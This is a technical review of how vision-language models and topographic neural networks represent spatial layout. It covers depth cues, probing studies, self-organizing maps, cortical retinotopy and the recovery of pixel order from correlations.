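On a level floor, a spot Z metres away appears fH/Z below the horizon in the image, where f is the camera's focal length and H is its height. More distant objects on the floor therefore appear higher in the image, and a model can often judge depth correctly from height alone. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) sorted the depth questions of an existing benchmark by whether this cue gives the right answer. The cue gave the right answer for 80.9% of the questions and the wrong answer for 10.7%. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model, answered 73.3% of the first group correctly but only 41.7% of the second.

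An intervention in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) supports the same explanation. Flipping the height positions inside the vision encoder changed depth answers that followed the cue more often than it changed other depth answers, by 25 to 36 percentage points.

As with the blinkers in the driving study, a model's activations can contain more accurate information than its answers. In *SpatialProbe*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked 18 vision-language models which of two objects in a simulated scene was above the other. The models were right 90.0% of the time when the object that looked higher really was higher, and 34.8% when it wasn't. Linear probes on the activations stayed between 81% and 96% accurate.

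Dan tested how much three models rely on simple two-dimensional cues when judging five relations, such as "touching" and "taller". The cue gave the right answer for exactly half of the statements. At low reasoning effort, the models scored 18 to 37 points higher when the cue was right. When given ground coordinates and a definition of each relation, they answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly, so their main difficulty was recovering the layout from the picture.

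The models' overhead maps of the scene compressed depth relative to width. For each map, Dan divided the spread of positions in depth by the spread in width, scaled so that an undistorted map scores 1. Copying positions straight from the picture gives 0.61 on the medium-difficulty scenes. GPT-5.5's maps also scored 0.61, and Claude Opus 5.5's scored 0.83.

The map a model draws can leave out information that its activations contain. In two smaller Qwen3-VL models, linear probes recovered the objects' ground positions far better than the models' maps did. But the probes did only about as well as a predictor given exact pixel measurements, so the activations may have contained measurements of the image rather than a reconstruction of the scene.

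### Swapping colours and positions

Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, argue that vision-language models represent scene layout, but that information about the objects' identities obscures it. They rendered scenes with a few coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders placed randomly on a floor, and filmed each with a moving camera. In 50 scenes, they swapped either the objects' colours or their positions and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same questions again.

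Exchanging colours changed 41.0% of the model's answers about which of two objects was closer to a third, and scrambling positions changed 48.6%. Wang and Gao expected exchanging colours not to affect the answers of a model that relies on positions, so they conclude that this model relies heavily on colour.

However, the questions identify objects by colour and shape, as in whether the purple sphere or the cyan cube is closer to the magenta cube. After the exchange, "magenta cube" may describe a different object or none at all, so even a model that located every object perfectly would often have to change its answer. The similar percentages therefore don't show that the model confuses what an object is with where it is.

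Scrambling the positions changed only 7.3% of the model's answers to questions about left, right, front and behind, even though many of the correct answers should have changed. The model seems to have answered these questions largely without using the layout.

### Removing identity from the activations

To find information about position, Wang and Gao subtracted the part of each activation vector that depends on the object's identity:

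1. Run the model on 16 frames of a scene. For each object, average the activation vectors of the patches it covers, then average over the frames. This gives one vector h per object and scene.
2. Assume that h is a sum of an identity part, a position part and noise.
3. Average the vectors of one type of object, such as red cubes, over many scenes. Because the positions are random, the position parts average out to the same constant for every type, leaving an estimate of the identity part.
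4. Find a set of perpendicular directions that spans these averages, and place them in the columns of a matrix W. With eight colours and three shapes there are 24 averages, and Wang and Gao kept 23 directions.
5. Remove those directions from every object's vector: h̃ = h − WWᵀh.

In a middle layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B before the projection, directions for colour accounted for 11.9% of the total squared activation, and directions for position accounted for 0.085%. The similarity between two objects' vectors was almost unrelated to how close the objects were (a rank correlation of 0.01). After the projection, the correlation was 0.61, and a probe could no longer identify colour better than chance. The method would miss any position information that lies along the removed directions or depends jointly on identity and position.

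Wang and Gao also measured the match using Dirichlet energy, which is low when objects that are close in the scene have similar activation vectors. For every pair of objects i and j at distance d, they computed a weight

wᵢⱼ = exp(−d²/2τ²)

where τ is half the median distance between objects in the scene. The energy is the sum over all pairs of

wᵢⱼ‖h̃ᵢ − h̃ⱼ‖²

so a large difference between vectors costs most when the objects are close together. To make scenes comparable, they divided the energy by its average after randomly reassigning the vectors to the objects. A ratio below 1 means that the vectors fit the layout better than a random assignment does.

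Suppose a cup, a plate and a lamp stand in a line at 0, 1 and 4 metres. The median distance is 3 metres, so τ is 1.5, and the weights are 0.80 for cup and plate, 0.14 for plate and lamp, and 0.03 for cup and lamp. If each object's activation is a single number, three possible codes give these results:

| Code for cup, plate, lamp | Energy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4 (true positions) | 2.48 | 0.30 |
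| 0, 4, 1 (plate and lamp exchanged) | 14.06 | 1.68 |
| 0, 0, 4 (cup and plate merged) | 2.62 | 0.25 |

The code that merges the cup and the plate gets a better (lower) ratio than the true positions do. A low ratio therefore shows that neighbours have similar vectors, but not that a model distinguishes one neighbour from another.

Wang and Gao found that the ratio was lowest in their models' middle layers, and they interpret this as evidence of a world-centred map. Two simpler explanations are possible. The vectors may reflect image layout, since objects that are close in the room are usually also close in the picture and patch tokens carry information about their position in it. Comparing the vectors with the objects' average positions in the frames would help separate image layout from scene layout. The map could also be viewer-centred. Averaging p(viewer) over the frames gives a fixed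 linear function of p(world) plus a constant, so even purely viewer-centred positions would tend to keep neighbours together after averaging.

Wang and Gao also changed an object's activations along the direction that a position probe reads. The probe's reading moved the intended way in 90% of trials, compared with 48% for a direction that the probe could not read. Like Sanghavi's removal of the depth direction, this experiment measured the effect on the probe, not on the model's answers.

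### From low energy to physical space

A theorem connects low Dirichlet energy to physical coordinates. The energy would be zero if all vectors were identical, so the theorem requires a minimum variation in several directions. Under this constraint, the vectors with the lowest energy vary along the smoothest patterns on the graph of objects, where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between objects i and j. For many objects spread evenly through a unit cube, the three smoothest non-constant patterns are cos πx, cos πy and cos πz. Each decreases as its coordinate increases, so together they determine a position, though they distort distances.

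The proof assumes that:

- the model's vectors have the lowest possible energy, which a low measured ratio does not establish;
- the number of objects grows without limit while τ shrinks towards zero, whereas the scenes held at most a dozen objects;
- the objects fill a cube evenly, whereas these objects all rested on a floor.

On a square floor, the third pattern would be cos πx · cos πy, which is unrelated to height. The theorem therefore describes an ideal that could serve as a training target, but it does not prove that existing models contain a map of physical space.

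Wang and Gao did train models towards this ideal. They added a penalty to the usual language-model loss:

loss = language loss + λ × energy

where λ sets the penalty's strength, and the energy is scaled so that shrinking all the vectors doesn't reduce it. They trained small additions to the weights of the middle layers for 500 steps on synthetic scenes, then tested the models on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of real rooms. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 35.6%, compared with 29.3% after the same training without the penalty. InternVL3-8B scored 42.4% instead of 36.7%. The largest gain for any type of question was 12.1 percentage points, on easy questions about relative direction.

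A penalty based on distances in the picture did not improve results, which suggests that the three-dimensional distances were responsible for the gain. The size of the gain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is less certain. Wang and Gao report that they used validation data to choose λ = 0.3, but in their comparison of penalty strengths, the model scores 29.5% at that value and 35.6% at λ = 3. If they chose λ = 3 because it did best on VSI-Bench itself, the reported gain is probably too high.

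### Keeping track of what is out of view

A room also contains objects outside the current picture. *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* (Yin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used probes to test ten models on four levels of spatial ability.

| Level | What the probe receives | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Visible structure | Activations for a video so far | Depth, the camera's position and direction, separate objects, and matches between views |
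| Objects out of view | The same, plus the appearance of an object seen earlier | The object's direction from the current camera |
| Prediction under movement | The video's activations and a camera movement | The activations for the view after the movement |
| Action | The video's activations and those for a picture of the goal | A movement towards the goal |

The videos came from ScanNet++, a collection of scanned indoor scenes, and each clip had 8, 12, 16 or 24 frames. Yin and colleagues tested the probes for the first three levels on 69 scenes that were not used to train the probes. The table shows five of the ten models. Lower values are better for depth loss and direction error.

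| Model | Depth loss | Matching between views | Camera-pose score | Direction error for unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast3R | 0.139 | 98.1% | 0.387 | 32.79° |
| VideoMAE | 0.297 | 91.2% | 0.203 | 36.45° |
| V-JEPA2 | 0.271 | 92.6% | 0.185 | 45.31° |
| DINOv2 | 0.142 | 95.6% | 0.041 | 65.38° |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.224 | 93.9% | 0.027 | 68.59° |

DINOv2 was almost as good as Fast3R at predicting visible depth, but its error in predicting an object's direction was twice as large. Random guesses would be off by 90° on average, and always guessing "behind" would probably do better, since the object is never in view. A model can therefore preserve the visible layout well but keep little usable information about the surrounding space.

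Fast3R is a special case because it was trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from many pictures, and its training data included ScanNet++, even some of the test scenes. Training on those scenes may explain part of its lead.

Across the ten models, direction error was closely related to how well a probe could read the camera's pose, meaning its position and direction (ρ = 0.76). The correlations with the other measures of visible structure were at most 0.43. Without Fast3R, the correlation with pose is still about 0.67. This link makes geometric sense because pointing to a lamp that was straight ahead before the camera turned requires information about how far the camera turned, which a detailed depth map of the current view doesn't provide.

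Image features do contain some information about camera movement. In *SeeSE3*, Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the difference between two frames' features gives the camera's movement between them. A linear readout failed for DINOv2, with an R² of −0.28, which is worse than always predicting the average movement. When a small trained network first transformed each frame's features, the differences tracked the movement closely. But this network was trained on other frames from the same scenes, whereas Yin and colleagues tested their probes in rooms not used for training. *Emergent Multi-View Geometry Through Self-Distillation* (2026) repeats the test and reports that features from models trained with information about motion did better than features learned from single views.

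A low direction error isn't enough to show that a model has retained information about the room. Yin and colleagues gave some of the trained probes only the current frame and the appearance of the missing object. The error rose by about 10° for V-JEPA2 and for Wan, a video generator, but by only 2° for VideoMAE, with an uncertainty range that included zero. VideoMAE's good result may therefore come mostly from clues in the current frame about the rest of the room.

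### Predicting and acting

To predict the next view, a model needs to combine its current activations with a movement. The probe for V-JEPA2 did use the movement, since it picked the next view's activations from eight candidates 18.8 percentage points more often when given the correct camera movement than when given a wrong one. But when it searched all the test views, it found the right activations only 13.0% of the time, compared with 19.9% for reusing the last frame's activations unchanged.

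Yang and colleagues described changes to a scene in words instead. When the question stated that an object had moved, a probe on the last token before the answer could often read the new position. Its success rate across scenes was 27.6 percentage points higher than when the same words described a different object. For rotations, the difference in reading the new orientation was only 4.7 points. The models' activations therefore reflected described movements much better than described rotations.

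Yin and colleagues first had a probe choose between two camera movements. It picked the one that led closer to the goal 76% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. A probe given only the two movements reached 68%, so the current view and the goal helped. In a harder version, the probe had to produce a movement itself. Replacing the goal with one from a different room turned the predicted movement by 30° to 46°, but the correct goal did not reliably bring the camera closer to its destination than the replacement did. The share of movements that made progress differed by −2.3 to +1.2 percentage points between the two, and every uncertainty range included zero. These probes were trained on only 1,024 short camera paths, so more training might extract more useful actions from the same activations.

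## Topographic maps: similar units placed side by side

None of the tests in the previous sections depends on the order in which a layer lists its units. Shuffling the units doesn't change the distances between activation vectors, so the distance tables, CKA scores and Betti numbers stay the same. The accuracy of the best linear probe doesn't change either. The network's output also stays the same if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. If P is the matrix that shuffles an activation vector a, and the next layer computes Wa, replacing W with WPᵀ gives WPᵀPa = Wa.

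Activation distances therefore carry no information about how the units are laid out, and an orderly layout does not guarantee orderly distances. In the example of a dot on a row of pixels, the raw pixels are in order, yet any two dot positions are equally far apart in activation space.

In an ordinary network, the order of the units within a token is arbitrary. But neurons in the brain have physical positions, and long connections between them take up space and use energy. Much of the brain consists of topographic maps, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring places or to similar things. Researchers have trained artificial networks to form such maps, partly to explain the brain's maps and partly in the hope that an orderly layout makes a network easier to understand.

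### The visual field on the cortex

The best-known topographic map is in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Tatsuji Inouye discovered it by comparing the paths of bullets through soldiers' skulls with the blind areas in their vision. Holmes and Lister made the same discovery independently, according to *Basal Dendrites of Layer-III Pyramidal Neurons do not Scale with Changes in Cortical Magnification Factor in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*.

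This map devotes far more cortex to the centre of gaze than to the edges of the visual field. The cortical magnification factor is an area of cortex divided by the area of the visual field it represents. For human V1, the same paper gives estimates of 16 square millimetres per square degree at 2° from the centre of gaze and 0.25 further out. Taking square roots converts these areas to lengths, so one degree of the visual field spans about 4 mm of cortex near the centre and 0.5 mm in the periphery.

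*Linking individual differences in human primary visual cortex to contrast sensitivity around the visual field* reports that the central 8° of the visual field took up almost half of V1. The size of this part ranged from 832 to 1,776 square millimetres per hemisphere among 29 people, but even the smallest V1 had a complete map, which was more compressed. In *Cortical magnification in human visual cortex parallels task performance around the visual field*, Benson, Kupers and colleagues (2021) measured 163 people and found that magnification also depends on the direction from the centre of gaze. People see better to the left and right of the centre than above and below it, and magnification follows a similar pattern.

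Retinotopy therefore preserves neighbourhoods but not distances, even up to scale. Neighbourhoods are also split at the vertical midline of the visual field. The left hemisphere processes the right half of the field and the right hemisphere the left half, so two points that almost touch across the midline can end up on opposite sides of the brain. An experimenter can see this order from outside, but that does not show whether the brain has any access to it.

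### Kohonen's self-organizing map

In 1982, Teuvo Kohonen proposed a simple procedure that produces topographic order without specifying in advance which unit should respond to what. Bednar and Williams (2016), in *Neural Maps*, use it to explain how the brain's maps could form. Each unit k has a fixed place on a sheet and a weight vector wₖ, which starts out random and has as many entries as the input. The procedure repeats these steps:

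1. Present an input s and find the unit whose weights are closest to it, meaning the one with the smallest ‖s − wₖ‖. This unit is the winner.
2. Move the weights of the winner and its neighbours towards the input: wₖ becomes wₖ + αhₖ(s − wₖ). Here α is the learning rate and hₖ = exp(−dₖ²/σ²), where dₖ is the distance on the sheet between unit k and the winner.
3. Gradually reduce α and the neighbourhood's width σ, so that large adjustments come first and fine ones later.

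Three units in a row are enough to show the effect. Each unit has a single weight, and the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the winner's weight moves halfway towards the input, an adjacent unit's weight moves a quarter of the way, and any other unit's weight stays the same.

| Input | Winner | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
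| 0.9 | Unit 2 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | Unit 1 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | Unit 3 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The weights start out of order, but after two inputs they increase along the row, and the third input spreads them further apart. If only the winning unit's weight were updated, the procedure would still sort the inputs into groups, but nothing would make similar groups end up side by side.

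Topographic error, a standard measure of how well such a map preserves neighbourhoods, is the share of inputs for which the two units with the closest weights are not adjacent on the sheet. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the starting weights above have an error of 50%, because any input below 0.5 is closest to units 1 and 3. After the third input, the error is zero. A low error doesn't mean the map preserves distances, because the error depends only on which two units are closest to each input.

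Bednar and Williams describe a larger example with 1,600 units on a 40-by-40 sheet. Each input is a 24-by-24-pixel image of one blurred spot. An image has 576 numbers, but the images differ only in the spot's horizontal and vertical position, so they lie on a two-dimensional surface in a 576-dimensional space. After training on 40,000 images, neighbouring units respond to spots in neighbouring positions, and the units together cover the whole image.

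Kohonen's procedure can produce a rotated or mirrored map, whereas an animal's maps always have the same orientation. In animals, chemical gradients guide growing nerve fibres to roughly the right places, and neural activity then refines the map. Kohonen's procedure also has to compare all the units on the sheet to find a single winner, which Bednar and Williams consider unrealistic for neurons. They think the procedure describes the patterns in maps well, but not the mechanism that produces them.

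### Five dimensions on a two-dimensional sheet

Position in the visual field has two dimensions, so it fits on a sheet, but V1 neurons also differ in other ways. Obermayer, Schulten and Blasdel's *A comparison between a neural network model for the formation of brain maps* (1991) uses five dimensions: two for position, two for the line orientation a neuron prefers and the strength of that preference, and one for how much the neuron favours one eye.

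No continuous one-to-one map can fit a five-dimensional region into a plane. A simpler case shows why. If a continuous one-to-one map took a filled square into a line, its image would be a segment, and the map from square to segment would be a homeomorphism. Removing a point from the middle of the segment leaves two pieces, but removing the corresponding point from the square leaves one. A homeomorphism can't change the number of pieces, so no such map exists. L. E. J. Brouwer proved the general result in the early 1910s.

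If each combination of features has its own place on the cortex, some nearly identical combinations must lie far apart. The map from places on the cortex to features can still be continuous. The cortex is then like a sheet of paper crumpled into a box, where the box is the space of features. Neighbouring points on the paper stay close together in the box, but points that are close together in the box may be far apart on the paper.

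Bednar and Williams illustrate this with a self-organizing map of horizontal position, vertical position and eye preference. The sheet folds back and forth between the two eyes while spreading out over the visual field. Colouring each unit by its preferred eye gives stripes like those in macaque V1.

Obermayer and colleagues compared the five-dimensional version with optical images of V1 from four macaques. In the monkeys, preferred orientation changed smoothly across most of the surface and repeated about every 0.71 mm. The smooth areas ended at isolated points called pinwheels, where all orientations meet. Preferred orientation turns through 180° around each pinwheel, and 359 pinwheels turned in one direction and 354 in the other, with about 5.5 pinwheels per square millimetre. Where lines of equal orientation ran parallel, they mostly crossed the eye-preference stripes at nearly right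 angles. Pinwheels tended to lie along the middle of the stripes.

The self-organizing map reproduced all these patterns. Its sheet folds through five dimensions while keeping its points evenly spaced, so it can't change quickly in every feature at once. Eye preference has to change slowly where orientation changes fastest, which puts pinwheels in the middle of the stripes. Where both change, they change in different directions, which explains the right angles.

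This is good evidence that V1's patterns come from fitting many features onto a sheet, but weaker evidence for Kohonen's procedure in particular. Obermayer and colleagues point out that other algorithms based on similar principles predict similar patterns.

Vision may not need a smooth map. According to Bednar and Williams, rodents have a retinotopic V1 and neurons with strong orientation preferences, but neurons with different preferences are scattered at random. Bednar and Williams consider it more important that the neurons cover all combinations of features, and say that the function of smoothness remains unclear.

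### Giving a trained network a map

In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) applied Kohonen's procedure to features from AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier. They recorded the 4,096 activations of its second-to-last layer for each of 50,000 photographs and trained a 20-by-20 self-organizing map on them, leaving AlexNet unchanged.

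Units that preferred animals and units that preferred inanimate objects formed large separate areas on the sheet. So did units that preferred things that are big in real life, such as chairs, and units that preferred small things, such as mugs. Human visual cortex has similar divisions. The sheet also had smaller clusters for faces and for scenes, although it lacked some other features of the brain's map.

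The large divisions did not appear when Doshi and Konkle used an untrained AlexNet or raw pixels, so they reflect similarities the network learned. But they don't require abstract concepts of "animal" or "size". Distorted pictures that kept only texture and rough form, and that people couldn't recognise, produced almost the same map of animals and objects (r = 0.93). Activation geometry is enough to build a new sheet of units whose layout reflects it, but it doesn't determine where a network's existing units sit.

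### Training the features and the map together

Margalit, Lee and colleagues trained a network to learn its features and its map at the same time (*A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex*, 2024). Their topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN) is an 18-layer convolutional network in which almost every convolutional unit has a fixed place on its layer's simulated sheet.

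Before training the TDANN, they used an ordinary trained copy of the network to choose these places. Units for neighbouring parts of the image went near each other, so retinotopy was built in. The researchers then repeatedly swapped pairs of units within small neighbourhoods, undoing any swap that made nearby units' responses to striped patterns less alike. Finally, they froze the positions, reset all the weights to random values and trained the network with

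loss = task loss + 0.25 × Σ(1 − corr(r, D))

where the sum runs over the layers. For pairs of units in the same neighbourhood, r lists how strongly their responses correlate, and D lists 1/(d + 1), where d is their distance on the sheet. The spatial term is low when units that sit closer together respond more alike. The task was to give altered copies of the same photograph similar activations, which requires no labels.

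The table compares the TDANN with brains and with a version trained without the spatial term. The ranges cover networks with different random starting weights. The first three rows compare an early layer with macaque V1, and the last compares a late layer with human ventral temporal cortex, which contains areas selective for faces and places.

| Measure | Brain | TDANN | No spatial term |
|---|---|---|---|
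| Smoothness of the orientation map | 0.68 | 0.64–0.83 | 0.28–0.39 |
| Pinwheel density | about 3.1 | 2.0–2.3 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Units sharply tuned to orientation | 45% | 20–31% | 35–50% |
| Effective dimensionality | 16.7 | 13.2 | 27.8 |

The spatial term made the orientation map much more like the macaque's, but it made the tuning of individual units less like that of macaque neurons. In the late layer, units selective for faces, places and other categories formed patches whose number and size did not differ significantly from those in eight people. However, the network also had patches for objects, which the people lacked, and its face patches lay on either side of a large place patch.

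Margalit and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best overall match on such comparisons, so the agreement is partly due to fitting, although a single weight had to suit both early and late layers. The training task also mattered. When they trained the network to name objects instead, no category patches formed in the late layer at the same weight.

The last row of the table shows that training can link layout and activation geometry, although the two are logically independent. Effective dimensionality is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance of the activations along one of their main directions. It equals k when the activations vary equally in k directions and not at all in others. Making neighbouring units respond alike reduces the number of directions in which activations vary independently. This changes the distances between images in activation space, and shuffling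 the units afterwards cannot undo the change.

The spatial term also lowered performance, with a linear readout naming the object in 43.9% of photographs, compared with 48.5% without the term. But it shortened the connections needed between layers. Margalit and colleagues suggest that the brain's maps are a similar compromise between performance and wiring length. *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to moving images and to maps of preferred motion direction, like those in the brain's motion area MT.

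### Similar weights or similar activity

Other spatial terms compare only immediate neighbours. Truong and Hasson (2025) tested two of these in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through weight similarity*, using small image classifiers with an 11-by-11 sheet of units near the output. One term penalised differences between neighbouring units' incoming weights, and the other low correlations between their activations.

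Only the penalty on weights produced a smooth map. Truong and Hasson measured smoothness with Moran's I, which is positive when neighbouring units have similar activations, about zero when activations are arranged at random, and negative when high and low values alternate. It was positive for networks trained with the weight penalty and negative for those trained with the activity penalty. In the activity-penalty networks, some pairs of units became almost identical while many others were uncorrelated, which reduced the penalty without creating a smooth map.

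Similar weights make this shortcut harder. If two units have incoming weights w and v, their weighted sums for any input x differ by at most ‖w − v‖‖x‖, so units with nearly equal weights must respond alike to every input. The result doesn't rule out activity-based maps in general. The TDANN's spatial term also uses activity, but it compares nearby pairs of units with more distant ones. Truong and Hasson found that this broader kind of penalty produced a very different layout from their local one.

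The networks with similar weights were also more robust to damage. When Truong and Hasson added noise to the final layer's weights, these networks lost 5% to 10% of their accuracy on handwritten digits, while those with similar activity lost 10% to 20%. Without noise, moderate spatial penalties lowered accuracy by up to 3%.

### One sheet for vision, sound and language

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) present a much larger topographic model, Topo-Omni, in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which processes images, sound and text, and placed units from all its layers on one continuous sheet. They then trained the model further on about 4,500 videos. One term in the training objective kept its outputs close to the original model's, and another rewarded similar responses in nearby units.

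Clusters formed for faces, scenes, written words, speech and several other categories. The face cluster's average responses to ten kinds of stimuli correlated at 0.88 with those of the face area in human brains. The correlations for scenes (0.63) and words (0.61) were not statistically significant. Part of the sheet also had smooth retinotopic maps, but without clear pinwheels.

A version trained without the spatial term matched the human response profiles about as well, so the brain-like responses were already present in the model, and the spatial term mainly changed where the units with those responses were located. The term did not reduce accuracy on a test that combines images, sound and text. Topo-Omni answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 43.7% for the version without the term. Starting from a capable model may have helped Topo-Omni keep its accuracy, whereas the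 TDANN had to learn its features under the spatial term from the beginning.

### Whether a map helps to interpret or control a network

When AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the 10% of vision-encoder units in Topo-Omni most selective for faces, the model identified almost no faces but still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. When they raised the activations of 15% of the face-selective units, it reported a face for nearly every picture.

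These experiments show that the model uses the face units, but not that their arrangement matters. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the same procedure can find and suppress face-selective units scattered across an ordinary network. The map groups these units into a compact target, which is essential for surgery or magnetic stimulation but unnecessary for a researcher who can edit any unit directly.

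Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested whether a map helps when interpreting a network with the usual tools. They trained small vision transformers on ImageNet-100, some with a penalty on weight differences between neighbouring units. For each of 20 classes, they found the 16 units the class activated most. They copied these units' activations from a picture of the class into the model's processing of another picture and measured the change in the model's scores. They divided this change by the change from copying 16 random units.

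| Strength of the penalty | Effect relative to random units | Average distance between the 16 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 |
| 1 | 2.79 | 9.95 |

With the strongest penalty, the selected units had 2.79 times the effect of random ones, compared with 1.68 times without a penalty. But single units became no easier to interpret. Their average selectivity was 0.236 with the strongest penalty and 0.234 without a penalty, on a scale from 0 (the unit responds equally to all classes) to 1 (it responds to only one class).

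Ranka and colleagues call the selected units "topographic clusters", but they chose them by activation, not position. Even with the strongest penalty, the selected units were only about 6% closer together than randomly chosen units, which would be 10.62 grid steps apart on average. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty made the most active units more influential, but does not show that influence became concentrated in small patches of the sheet. Copying a compact patch of 16 adjacent units would directly test whether it did.

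The statistical evidence is also limited because the 60 comparisons at each penalty strength come from only three trained models. A test on the three models' averages was not significant (p = 0.082). The strongest penalty also lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 59.6%.

Layout matters more when an intervention can't pick out individual units. An electrode in the brain affects all the neurons around it, so predicting its effect requires a model in which units have positions. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, used TDANNs to plan electrical stimulation in two macaques with electrode grids in their inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects.

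The researchers first recorded the monkeys' neural responses to 4,000 pictures. They then slid a simulated electrode grid over the model's sheet until the responses under its electrodes best matched the recorded ones, which paired each real electrode with a place in the model. A simulated current raised the activity of nearby model units, with an effect that fell off exponentially with distance. The researchers searched for the electrodes and pictures for which this stimulation should most strongly change the choice between two images, and tested the best candidates in the monkeys.

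In the first experiment, the predicted and actual changes in the monkeys' choices correlated at 0.58 and 0.53, but stimulation did not shift the choices significantly overall. Only one monkey could complete the second experiment, because the other's recordings had deteriorated. Stimulation shifted this monkey's choices in the intended direction (p = 0.043), but the model did not predict which electrodes and pictures would have the larger effects (r = 0.09). Mehrer and colleagues had no time to test randomly chosen electrodes and pictures, which might have shifted the monkey's choices just as much.

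## Whether a system has access to its own spatial order

An anatomist who knows what each neuron in V1 responds to can see that the neurons form a map of the visual field. But the brain itself has only the neurons' activity, and a neuron that responds to light at the top of the visual field sends the same kind of electrical pulses as one that responds to light at the bottom.

### Signals without coordinates

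The German philosopher Hermann Lotze raised this problem in the nineteenth century. Koenderink (1990), in *The brain a geometry engine*, restates it with the example of a physicist who measures the light at many places. If the physicist notes the coordinates of each measurement, the notes form a picture. Without coordinates, they are only a record, a set of numbers in no particular order. The optic nerve delivers a record of one to ten million signals. A record lacks what Lotze called local sign, which is whatever marks a signal, for the system itself, as coming from a particular place.

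The argument runs as follows:

1. A nerve signal can be stronger or weaker, but it doesn't carry the coordinates of the place it came from.
2. Nothing inside the brain looks at where the active neurons lie. Anything that did would be a second observer, whose own vision would need explaining.
3. Any spatial order that the brain can use must therefore come from relations among the signals.

Lotze foresaw that anatomists would find orderly maps in the brain and warned against mistaking them for local signs. Koenderink complains that neuroscientists generally make this mistake.

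Koenderink compares a jigsaw puzzle with a mosaic of equal-sized stones, each of a single colour, to explain which relations could help. Anyone can reassemble a scrambled jigsaw because the edges show which pieces belong together. A scrambled mosaic has no such clues unless someone numbered the stones first. For nerve signals, correlation can serve the same purpose as matching edges. Neighbouring places in a scene often have similar brightness, so signals from neighbouring receptors tend to rise and fall together, and simple circuits can measure this correlation.

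### An animal with three eyespots

Koenderink imagines an animal with three eyespots in a row, P, Q and R, and asks whether it can work out that Q lies between P and R. The eyespots' fields of view overlap, and the animal's brain has six cells. A, B and C each receive signals from one eyespot, D and E from two adjacent ones, and F from all three.

Count two cells as correlated if they share an eyespot, and every cell as correlated with itself:

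| Cell | Eyespots | Correlated with |
|---|---|---|
| A | P | A, D, F |
| B | Q | B, D, E, F |
| C | R | C, E, F |
| D | P, Q | A, B, D, E, F |
| E | Q, R | B, C, D, E, F |
| F | P, Q, R | A, B, C, D, E, F |

One cell covers another if it is correlated with everything the other is correlated with. D covers A and B, E covers B and C, and F covers all the others. The parts of a line P–Q–R contain one another in the same pattern. The segment PQ contains P and Q, the segment QR contains Q and R, and the whole line contains all these parts. Q is the only point in both segments, just as B is the only single-eyespot cell that both D and E cover, so Q lies between P and R. This result depends only on the correlations between the six cells, so shuffling them would not change it.

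The overlapping fields of view add weaker correlations, for instance between A and B, so the animal needs a threshold. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.6 reproduces the table if each cell adds up its inputs, all eyespots vary equally, adjacent eyespots correlate at 0.3, and P and R don't correlate.

The example relies on more built-in order than it may seem. D and E each combine signals from adjacent eyespots, and the pattern of covering reflects that wiring. If D received signals from P and R instead of P and Q, the same procedure would put R in the middle. The correlations among A, B and C alone would still give the right order if only adjacent fields of view overlap.

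Koenderink describes the structure as available to the animal itself, not just to an outside observer. But the structure would matter to the animal only if some later process used it, for instance to steer, and the example doesn't specify one. Koenderink also reports a more general mathematical result that, under conditions that can be stated exactly, correlations are enough to reconstruct a sensory space's number of dimensions, its neighbourhoods, and simple geometry such as which points lie on a line.

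### Putting shuffled pixels back in place

*Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* (Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues, 2007) tested whether one can recover the original positions of pixels in real images after shuffling them in the same unknown way in every image. A single shuffled image gives little evidence of where its pixels belong. With many images, one can compare how each pixel's brightness varies from image to image, which helps show which pixels belong near each other.

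Their method has four steps:

1. For every pair of pixels, compute the correlation ρ of their brightness across all images.
2. Convert it to a distance, √(−log|ρ|). A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.32, and a correlation of 0.1 gives 1.52. The formula ignores the sign of ρ because pixels on opposite sides of an edge can be close together and strongly anticorrelated.
3. Link each pixel to its four nearest neighbours, and replace every distance with the length of the shortest path through the links. This step is necessary because the distances from step 2 are proportional to true distances only for nearby pixels.
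4. Find the arrangement of points on a plane that best fits these path lengths.

Le Roux and colleagues used pictures of objects on cluttered backgrounds, reduced to 27 by 27 pixels. The root-mean-square error in the recovered positions was 9.25 pixels with 10 images, 1.68 with 100 and 1.21 with 1,000, so about a thousand images are enough to place the pixels roughly where they belong. For handwritten digits, they had to leave out the border pixels, which are almost always white. A pixel that never changes has no correlations with other pixels, so nothing in the data indicates its position.

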